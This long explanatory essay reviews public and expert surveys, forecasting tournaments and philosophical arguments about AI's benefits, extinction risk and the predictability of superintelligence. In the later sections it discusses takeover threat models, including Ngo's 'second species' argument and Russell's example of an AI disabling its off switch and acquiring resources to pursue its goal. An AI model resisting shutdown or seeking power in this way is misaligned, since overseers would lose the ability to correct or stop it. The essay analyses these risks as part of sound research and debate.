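In the German surveys, danger also did not seem to dominate people's overall judgment of AI. Brauner and colleagues found that ratings of benefit predicted whether people saw AI's effects as positive or negative more strongly than ratings of risk did, by a factor of about two for the public and three for the experts. Tversky and Kahneman's gamblers did roughly the reverse, giving losses about twice the weight of gains. But "useful" and "positive" mean nearly the same thing to many people, which would inflate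 the estimated influence of benefit.

### Evidence that the two can rise together

In *Beyond Risk Reduction*, Ding, Wu and Wang (2026) report a different pattern in China, based on face-to-face interviews with 6,617 adults across 31 provinces and regions. On scales from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.97 for AI's benefits and 4.50 for its risks, both above the midpoint of 4. These averages alone do not show that the same people saw both, since a country split between enthusiasts and worriers could have the same averages.

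People who considered themselves better informed about AI rated both its benefits and its risks higher. People who saw more risk were also slightly more willing to accept AI products, with a correlation of 0.11. *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions* likewise reports that people who saw more risk in medical AI had somewhat more favourable attitudes to it. If people judged AI by a single good or bad feeling, those who saw more risk would see less benefit and be less willing to accept it. They may instead have taken both benefits and risks as signs of a powerful technology, much as Jones does.

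The survey method may also explain part of the Chinese result. Ding and colleagues measured both benefit and risk by asking people how far they agreed with statements. Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, and they would score high on both. The team also excluded more than a third of those interviewed because they had answered "do not know" to key questions, so the results describe people with definite opinions about AI. Germans and Chinese people may therefore differ less in this respect than the two surveys suggest.

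### What a single question conceals

Many surveys can't show whether people keep a great benefit and a great danger in view together, because they put the two on one scale. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes, one question reads: "do you think the benefits outweigh the risks, or the risks outweigh the benefits?" Answers run from 1, for risks definitely outweighing benefits, to 7, for the reverse. Someone who thinks both are trivial would choose 4, and so would someone who expects either paradise or extinction and can't say which matters more.

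Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed how 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories answered the World Values Survey question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. General optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of a favourable answer and among the leading predictors in all 24 samples. People may be judging AI largely by a broad feeling about technology, or they may be reasoning that science has mostly turned out well and AI will too. A question with only one scale cannot distinguish these explanations or detect mixed feelings.

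When people answer in their own words, they mention many benefits and dangers. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) sorts the answers of 330 Americans who resembled the population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics. The most common fear was fewer jobs (144 mentions), and 49 mentions were of AI becoming uncontrollable. The most common hopes were better services such as medical care (74) and help with repetitive tasks (65). The hope for more jobs had 22 mentions.

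Most of these hopes and fears are about ordinary stakes. Weighing relief from dull work against the loss of jobs is much easier than weighing a cure for ageing against human extinction. People's ability to do the first is weak evidence that they can do the second, particularly because their concern grows so little with the size of the stakes.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

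Critics of the focus on extinction often argue that it distracts from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain saw different portrayals of AI's risks, according to DIZH, a digital research programme run by Zurich's universities. Participants remained highly concerned about present problems even after reading dramatic warnings. Hoes told the University of Zurich that talk of distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

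Hoes and Gilardi's result is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, but it doesn't count against the affect heuristic, which predicts that a frightening story about one danger will, if anything, make other dangers seem worse. Both of the worries they compared are about dangers. To test whether a great danger makes people overlook a great benefit, researchers would need to warn people of extinction and then ask what AI might do for medicine or living standards.

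In the British half of the replication by Efendic and colleagues, another 192 people read about both the risks and the benefits of each technology before rating them again. This came close to a related test, but the team left these participants' answers out of the analysis because an experiment cannot show how information about one side affects judgements of the other if people read about both.

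## Do experts judge such stakes better?

Experts seem better than the public at recognizing that a technology could bring both great benefit and great danger, but there is much less evidence that they can put reliable numbers on either. In September 2026, millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and that some put it at 10 or 20 percent or far higher. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the online panic that followed and links it to a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic.

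### Danger and benefit on one panel

Some of the most recent estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. Its experts are computer scientists, economists and technologists, according to the first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel also includes members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record of short-term prediction.

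The panel forecast AI's dangers in May and June 2026 and its benefits a few weeks later. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. For many questions, panelists considered both slow progress, in which AI is merely a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

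| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| Life expectancy in the United States in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

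A catastrophe here means that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. That would be over 800 million people today, but far short of extinction.

Rapid progress increases both the dangers and the benefits, as Jones argues. But the benefits experts forecast are far from unbounded. With rapid progress, the median expert expects rich economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050, a rate that would double output about every 14 years, and sees a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10 percent or more. Experts expect life satisfaction to stay almost flat.

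The comparison is somewhat unfair to the upside. The institute asked for the probability of an extreme disaster, but its questions about benefits covered ordinary quantities such as growth and life expectancy, not extreme outcomes such as AI ending ageing. If most of the expected benefit lies in such unlikely outcomes, these medians do not reflect it.

Experts sometimes think disaster is more likely than the public does. The median expert saw a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, while the public's median was 35 percent.

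### Researchers who expect both extremes

An older survey can show whether the same person expects both extremes, which medians cannot. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research) reports the answers that 2,778 AI researchers gave in October 2023. The survey asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100 percent probability among long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, such as human extinction.

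Most respondents, 64 percent, gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. About 68 percent thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, yet 48 percent of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good outcome. Grace and colleagues point out that such views do not fit on a single line from optimism to pessimism. The median estimate for the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent, and the mean was 9 percent.

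In a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21 percent of the public, according to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). This agrees with the German finding that experts' ratings of risk and benefit are less strongly opposed than the public's.

O'Donovan and colleagues ran their own survey of 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and got much less dramatic results. In total, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. When asked for their biggest worry, only 3 percent named existential risk, while 11 percent named malicious use and 9 percent misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology.

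The two surveys conflict less than they appear to. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5 percent chance and large-scale fraud is nearly certain may well worry more about fraud. The 3 percent also excludes worries about "alignment and control", another 4 percent, which the team put in a separate category.

Both surveys could have attracted an unusual set of people. About 15 percent of the researchers whom Grace's team contacted took part, and O'Donovan's team analysed answers from about 4 percent of those it invited. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Katja Grace defends her survey, reports that the median chance of extinction or something similar was also 5 percent among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Keen worriers therefore did not produce the headline figure. But the match is not entirely reassuring, because some people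 who have barely considered the question may use "5 percent" to mean "unlikely, but not ridiculous".

### Four months of argument

If experts disagree because they have different information, discussion should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Over four stages, participants forecast threats from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other sources. They had incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that made others' forecasts more accurate.

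In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median domain expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Individual estimates varied far more than these medians, and the highest among the superforecasters was about 100 billion times the lowest. Four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

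A follow-up project looked for the source of the disagreement. It brought together a concerned group, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and a sceptical group, which put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups searched for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. On average, the answer to one of the best questions would narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about 1 point. Evidently, a few more years of news would not resolve their disagreement.

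In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) study the dispute over whether AI will transform society at all, a question that comes before whether the change would be good or bad. They trace the dispute to beliefs about whether machines can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress keeps accelerating. Knowing how to build AI doesn't settle any of these questions. They also cite Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, who has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own fears to being "mildly depressed". If Hinton is right, experts are no more immune to the affect heuristic than anyone else.

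### How the forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by 2025. Both superforecasters and experts had badly underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

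The experts did better on AI, though still poorly. Over all the settled questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because both had also been too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or assuming that current trends would continue. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend. Because both groups had erred in the same direction on AI, averaging their forecasts could not have corrected the mistake.

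The people with the best short-term record don't agree about extinction. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. Faster progress than expected doesn't prove the pessimists right either, since the LEAP experts think it would bring larger benefits as well as larger dangers.

### Five percent or one in tens of millions

The wording of a question can change an answer at least as much as expertise does. Grace's team asked one random group of researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". It asked another group how likely this was to happen because people could not control advanced AI. The second event is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely. Yet the median answer was 5 percent for the first question and 10 percent for the second.

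Their forecasts of timing were just as inconsistent. On average, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a gap of nearly 70 years is hard to justify.

In a survey that accompanied the tournament, college graduates who were asked for a percentage gave a median estimate of 2 percent for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the team first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". According to Grace and colleagues, the answers about AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower, which would be about one in tens of millions.

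The follow-up changed two things at once, so the examples may have mattered more than the switch to odds. People who have just read about lightning may pick a number near the one they saw, while people with a percentage to fill in tend to think of whole numbers. Neither method obviously reveals what they "really" believe. Many may have had no particular probability in mind until the survey asked for one. (Exaggerating a known small chance when choosing a gamble is a different problem.)

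AI Impacts doubts that the effect undermines its survey. Grace argues that a researcher who believed the chance was 0.0001 percent and wanted to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She also notes that people who have thought more about the subject, and have had more time to come across other examples of rare events, give similar or somewhat higher estimates. As of October 2025, she knew of only one observation of the effect. These are good reasons not to divide the researchers' 5 percent by a million, though they don't show that 5 percent is right.

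A probability of catastrophe is hard to interpret without knowing what question the experts were asked. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. LEAP's median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 only a 1 percent chance, even with rapid progress. But in MIT's study, a catastrophe could be a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms. MIT also reports means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP's figure is a median.

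Even professional forecasters can misdescribe what their own questions measure. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first LEAP report and its post *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected that it had presented predictions of what panelists would later say as probabilities of the events themselves. The two can differ widely. For example, a forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, and also certain that a quarter of the panel will call it rapid, should answer 25 percent to a question about the panel and zero to a question about rapid progress.

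### Large revisions

Experts have also revised their forecasts quickly. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' average forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. By autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it was 2047.

Researchers' estimates of extinction risk hardly moved. The median answers to the two questions that Grace's team asked in both 2022 and 2023 stayed at 5 and 10 percent, and the mean probability given to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent. This is odd if faster progress makes catastrophe more likely, as the LEAP experts believe. Perhaps researchers had become more confident about safety, or perhaps their estimates of extinction risk never had much to do with their forecasts of progress.

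Experts and superforecasters continued to revise their forecasts in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers that 264 of them gave in the summer of 2025 with their answers nine months later. They rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

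The panel also predicted the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, made a much larger change in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author who expected it soonest gave it even odds of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

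Even a forecaster with good judgement may make a big revision. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the 10th percentile of his forecast for superintelligence at 2027 and the 90th at 2195. Anyone that uncertain should change their forecast a lot when good evidence arrives. But a government that had planned around the middle of the earlier range would now have far less time than it thought.

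### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident because they have records of millions of them, but there is no comparable record of technologies causing human extinction. Astronomers can use physics to estimate the risk from asteroids, but no theory of AI supports a similar calculation. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and nobody can check whose judgement is good for an event like this.

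Suppose one forecaster gives extinction this century a 1 percent chance and another gives it 0.01 percent. Their estimates differ a hundredfold, but humanity's survival would barely help us choose between them, because the first gave survival a 99 percent chance and the second gave it 99.99 percent. People usually rely instead on a forecaster's record on shorter-term questions, but the tournament's results showed no link between that record and views on extinction.

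Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a risk estimate based on intuition does not meet that standard. They favour policies that make sense across a wide range of risks.

The usual reply is that nobody can avoid guessing. Grace argues in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that policy decisions are already large bets on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes the guesses down. Suppose a safety rule would reduce the total value in society by 1 unit and a catastrophe would reduce it by 1,000. A government that compares expected values and rejects the rule is acting as though the rule would cut the chance of catastrophe by less than 1 in 1,000. If the government refuses to state a probability, it still acts on this assumption but hides it from critics.

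The reply is a good answer to anyone who treats "no reliable estimate" as "no risk", but it proves less than people sometimes suppose. The choice in the example implies only that the reduction in risk is below a threshold, and only if the government is maximising expected value. A cheap measure that also prevents fraud and cyberattacks may be worth adopting at almost any probability of extinction. For such measures, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the probability hardly matters. It matters a great deal for decisions that sacrifice a lot, such as halting the development of a technology, but an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand is least useful for those decisions.

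Grace says the forecasts are rough and that people should often respond to them with more dedicated analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers. Her position is closer to her critics' than the dispute suggests. The surveys are good evidence that many informed people do not consider the chance of an AI catastrophe negligible, but poor evidence for whether that chance is 1 percent or 10 percent.

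### Writing the disaster and pricing it separately

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a more disciplined way to produce estimates. They think the main obstacle is identifying the possible harms, which must happen before anyone can estimate their probabilities. Drug regulators know what liver damage looks like and need only find out how often a new drug causes it, whereas nobody can list all the ways advanced AI might do great harm. Analysts also tend to assume that the worst disaster they have seen is the worst possible, a habit called the Lucretius problem.

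Their starting point is a standard model from insurance, in which the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each disaster:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, the expected loss per year is the average number of disasters per year times the average loss per disaster. If a disaster happens once in 50 years on average and costs $500 billion, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. If analysts have overlooked a second kind of disaster that is just as frequent and costly, the true figure is $20 billion, and studying the first kind more closely won't reveal the error.

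Carpenter and colleagues would divide the work among three groups. The first would write detailed scenarios of catastrophes that have never happened, including what might cause each one and what might limit the damage. Insurance underwriters would then estimate the probability and cost of each scenario, and decision-makers would combine the results. The groups would repeat the process regularly to identify more of the possible disasters that no one had yet imagined.

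The writers and underwriters would work independently, which is probably the most valuable part of the plan. People often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely, so a writer who has spent weeks on a plague or a power failure is a bad judge of its odds. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to correct exaggerated fears as well as complacency, since underwriters could give an elaborate but implausible story very low odds.

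The plan has a precedent in American terrorism insurance. In a 2024 exercise, the federal government asked insurers to estimate their likely losses from a car bomb in central Atlanta that combined 100 pounds of TNT with radioactive caesium. It specified the street corner, the time of day and the wind. Insurers were to assume that the bomb went off, so the exercise covered only the easier half of what Carpenter and colleagues want. Underwriters know what buildings in Atlanta are worth, but for AI they would also have to estimate how likely each disaster is, with no more past cases to go on than the researchers in the surveys had. Because no policy could pay out after extinction, they also have no experience of pricing it.

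## Can people predict what a more capable mind would do?

Forecasters of AI lack past cases to learn from, and they may face a deeper problem in predicting what a superintelligence would do, because it is by definition far more capable than they are (some critics doubt that the idea of superintelligence is coherent). People can often predict the result of a more capable agent's actions without predicting the actions themselves, but only if they know what the agent wants.

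The usual argument for doubting that people can predict what a more capable mind would do is an analogy with animals. When humans appeared, chimpanzees could not have foreseen cities, vaccines or the loss of their forests. A chimpanzee has no concept of a vaccine, so it could not even have considered the possibility and judged it unlikely. A chimpanzee that worried about humans would probably have expected fights over food, not the loss of its forest to people who wanted timber and bore it no ill will. If a superintelligence would be as far beyond people as people are beyond chimpanzees, its most important effects, good and bad, may be missing from every list of scenarios people write.

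### From Vinge's wall to Russell's gorillas

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made an influential version of the comparison in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, but humans can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines able to run such simulations much faster than humans would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He wrote that science-fiction writers who tried to work out in detail what technology might do were already running into "an opaque wall across the future".

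Vinge's considered claim was milder than that image. When members of an email list pressed him on it, in an exchange collected as *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), he replied that progress under superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. But he said this left the form of the later world wide open, and that he liked to speculate about it. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped for a theory specific enough to criticise, but he gave up and concluded that Vinge just seemed to mean that big changes would come with superhuman minds.

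The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the analogy to ask about power. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he notes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human line about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now survive only as long as humans allow. His "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines. Better prediction alone would not solve this problem, since a gorilla that understood logging perfectly still could not stop it.

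Russell connects the two problems with examples of machines that pursue a sensible goal by terrible means. One machine, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives every living person tumours so it can test millions of compounds. Another corrects the acidity of the oceans using a reaction that consumes a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. People can guard against these two disasters because Russell thought of them, but he doubts that anyone could think of every such disaster. A system with global reach also can't have a trial run. Russell writes that someone with nothing but the analogy to go on could only call for a ban on human-level AI, and he would rather find out exactly why better AI might be bad.

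Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) sets out what else has to be true. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as versatile as a person. Ngo's "second species" argument has four parts. It says that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that the goals will conflict with what people want, and that the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. Ngo sees a significant chance of all this unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

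Only the first of these four premises is about intelligence. The other three have to be shown for AI, though the analogy makes them easy to take for granted because humans plainly do have large-scale goals that conflict with the interests of gorillas. In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo argues that many kinds of training reward the pursuit of goals, and that human desires are too complex for existing tools to instil reliably. The history of apes is no evidence for either claim, because both are about how engineers build AI.

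### A proof of unpredictability

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to prove in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. He argues that a person who could predict every decision of a superintelligence could make the same decisions, and so would be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict all of its decisions.

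At most, this proof shows that nobody can predict every decision. Somebody might still predict most of them, or the ones that matter, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. The proof also has a gap, because a child with a copy of a chess program can predict its every move by running the copy, without being any good at chess. Developers do something similar when they test an AI before release, although they learn only about the situations they think to test.

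Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem from computer science, which implies that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will produce a particular output. But engineers only need to understand the program they are building, and they may be able to design it to make that easier.

Yampolskiy now draws the much stronger conclusion that general superintelligence should be permanently banned, while people keep narrow systems that, for example, cure specific diseases. In September 2026 he told the podcast The Great Simplification that people cannot verify a system's safety if they cannot predict what it is capable of. Someone testing a program that books flights can list the likely mistakes, such as booking a flight that leaves after the traveller needs to arrive. Nobody can write such a list for a system that invents new physics. He is probably right that testing alone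 cannot guarantee safety. But people can know something important about what an agent will do without being able to list its actions.

### Knowing who will win

In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains how someone can predict that a more capable player will win without predicting the player's moves. He does not know what move Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, would make in a given position. If he always knew, he could play the same moves and would be at least as good as Kasparov. He can only guess the move that looks best to him, and he would guess the same move for an ordinary grandmaster. Yet he confidently predicts that Kasparov would beat the grandmaster. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction about how the game ends.

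Clever moves and random moves can be equally hard to predict but lead to very different results. Yudkowsky imagines writing down, for every chess position, the probability he would give to each move Kasparov might make. A computer then picks its moves at random using those probabilities. On every turn, his forecast of the computer's move is the same as his forecast of Kasparov's, but he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. A move that surprises him is probably a blunder if the computer made it, but if Kasparov made it, Kasparov has probably seen something he missed.

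*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes how people generally become less confident about a program's exact actions, and more confident about the outcome, as the program becomes more intelligent. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its moves, but they knew that it would try to win.

Such predictions depend on knowing the goal. Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. Yudkowsky cannot predict any of the turns, but he can predict the arrival because he knows that his friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the roads. If he rode with an equally good driver without knowing the destination, he could be sure they would reach it but could not predict where they would end up.

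People who expect a superintelligence are in roughly this position. A more capable system is more likely to achieve its goal, but they are unsure what that goal will be. In a comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, Nick Bostrom suggested that because people will create the first superintelligence, one might predict the world after it by working out what values its creators will have. He assumed that the creators would succeed in passing on their values, which Russell and Ngo doubt. If they fail and the machine's goals conflict with people's, Russell expects the machine to achieve its goals and people not to achieve theirs.

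Some predictions about a more capable mind should hold for almost any goal it might have. Russell points out that a robot cannot fetch coffee if someone has switched it off, so a sufficiently intelligent one has a reason to disable its off switch. Money and computing power would also be useful for most goals. If he is right, people can foresee some worrying behavior from a superintelligence without knowing its goal. But he reaches this conclusion by reasoning about goals and incentives, so it doesn't depend on the comparison between humans and gorillas.

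Chess also makes prediction look easier than it is, because everyone knows the rules. Yudkowsky (2015) observes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice cannot imagine everything a powerful chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over. Outside chess, people understand some rules better than others. They know enough chemistry to be confident that no mind could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. They understand human psychology much less well, so they have less reason to be confident about what a superintelligence could persuade them to do.

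### Dogs, gorillas and lice

Even if the comparison with animals is sound, people cannot tell from it whether to expect a good or bad outcome. There are hundreds of millions of dogs, and many have food, shelter and medical care. Gorillas are endangered. Chickens are among the most numerous birds on earth, but most live short lives in crowded sheds. None of these species could have foreseen what would happen to it. The outcome depended on what people wanted from each animal, or from the land it lived on. Cleverness did not decide it, since gorillas are cleverer than chickens.

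Counting the species that humans have wiped out, and the very few they have made pets, is a poor way to estimate how a superintelligence would treat people. It assumes that people would fare like a species picked at random, when the superintelligence's designers will at least be trying to make it treat people better than that.

Wider uncertainty does not automatically favour caution. Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 10 percent chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 10 percent chance of one worth −100, and otherwise expects no change. The expected value is zero. If the forecaster then considers how poorly chimpanzees would predict human actions, and decides that both extremes could be ten times as large, the expected value is still zero. The analogy supports caution only with a further premise, such as that the bad outcome is irreversible and the good one can wait, or that most goals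 an AI might acquire would be bad for people.

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, the programmer Hal Finney questioned whether lesser creatures are as helpless as the analogy suggests. Butterflies do not understand people, but they fly away from large animals, which is a good enough model of human behaviour for their purposes. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived around people without knowing anything of human culture. Finney thought that humans might likewise predict some simple aspects of superhuman behaviour without understanding the thoughts behind it. His point is fair, but all his examples are species that survived. The dodo's instincts had served it well for a very long time, but it had no fear of the sailors who reached its island, and it died out after they arrived.

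### What apes could not do

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) calls the analogy between humans' power over chimpanzees and AI's potential power over humans "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. A human without help or education might fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so culture and technology may explain human power better than intelligence alone does. The analogy's biggest weakness is that chimpanzees didn't deliberately steer human evolution, while people will control many aspects of how they build AI.

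Developers choose the data and the training method, but this does not guarantee control of the result. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) warns that training can produce unexpected capabilities, so even the kinds of things a system can do are hard to predict. People who find the analogy unconvincing can still be worried. Carlsmith leaves open whether people's control will be good enough. In 2021 he put the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 percent.

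People can also think about the problem in advance. Apes never debated whether humans would be dangerous, and they had no way to make humans less so. People may reason badly about superintelligence, but they can look for designs that are easier to understand, or decide not to build it.

People can also often check an answer they could not have found, which a chimpanzee given a vaccine could not do. Mathematicians had tried since 1939 to settle the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. According to the conjecture, if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, then some other polynomial map must reverse the first one. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao discusses a counterexample found with the AI model Fable, which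 shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. A mathematician can check such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different points land in the same place, so that no map can send both of them back. Tao notes that this one is extremely quick to verify, and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

Most important decisions about AI are harder to check than that. A trial can test an AI-designed drug even if nobody understands how the AI designed it, though some side effects take years to appear. But if an AI recommends a plan for the economy and predicts that it will make people better off in fifty years, the only direct way to test the prediction is to wait fifty years.

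*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) warns that relying on such answers could turn even mathematics into "a domain of received truth", where people accept results on authority instead of following the demonstration themselves. This objection applies to a proof too long for anyone to read, even if a computer confirms every step, but mostly not to a counterexample that a person can verify by hand.

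### Is anything beyond human understanding?

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the analogy with chimpanzees. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind can understand. The idea resembles a basic result in computing that a universal computer, given enough time and memory, can carry out any computation that any other computer can. A laptop and a supercomputer therefore differ in speed and capacity but not in which problems they can eventually solve. Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations is similarly universal, that humans have it and chimpanzees don't, and that there is no higher level. In his view, an AI might think faster and remember more, but people can use computers to make up the difference.

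Differences in speed and memory could still be enormous. Carlsmith, drawing on Bostrom, notes that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips can run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times as fast. These figures do not translate directly into speed of thought. But if a mind thought a million times faster than a person, the person would need more than a century to retrace an hour of its reasoning, which is far too long to help with a decision. People could ask other AIs to summarise the reasoning, but they would have to trust the summary.

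Memory raises a similar difficulty. In the 1998 discussion, Damien Sullivan mentioned the claim that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747. Its engineers understand it collectively, which fits Deutsch's argument, but each has to take most of it on trust.

Vinge thought speed was the less important difference. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for "a thousand years of doggy living", would ever arrive at a human insight. Deutsch could also answer no, since he thinks dogs lack the universal ability. They disagree about whether there is another step above humans as large as the one from dogs to humans. There is no direct evidence either way, because nobody has met a mind that has taken such a step. The theory of computation does not settle the question, since an ordinary laptop is a universal computer, but time and memory alone do not enable it to come up with explanations.

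Even if Deutsch is right, people might still be unable to foresee what a superintelligence would do. Following an explanation is much easier than thinking of it first. Deutsch agrees with the philosopher Karl Popper that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who predicted a discovery in full detail would already have made it. This argument is close to Yampolskiy's proof, but it also applies to human scientists. Some of the unpredictability that people attribute to superintelligence is therefore the ordinary unpredictability of research, which a superintelligence would do much faster.

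### How far ahead could a superintelligence see?

Superintelligent minds would have trouble seeing the future too. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, argue that chaos limits what any mind can predict, however intelligent it is. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially:

error after time t = initial error × e^(λt)

Here λ measures how fast errors grow. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches the largest size that the forecaster can tolerate, which happens after this time:

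T = (1/λ) × ln(largest tolerable error / initial error)

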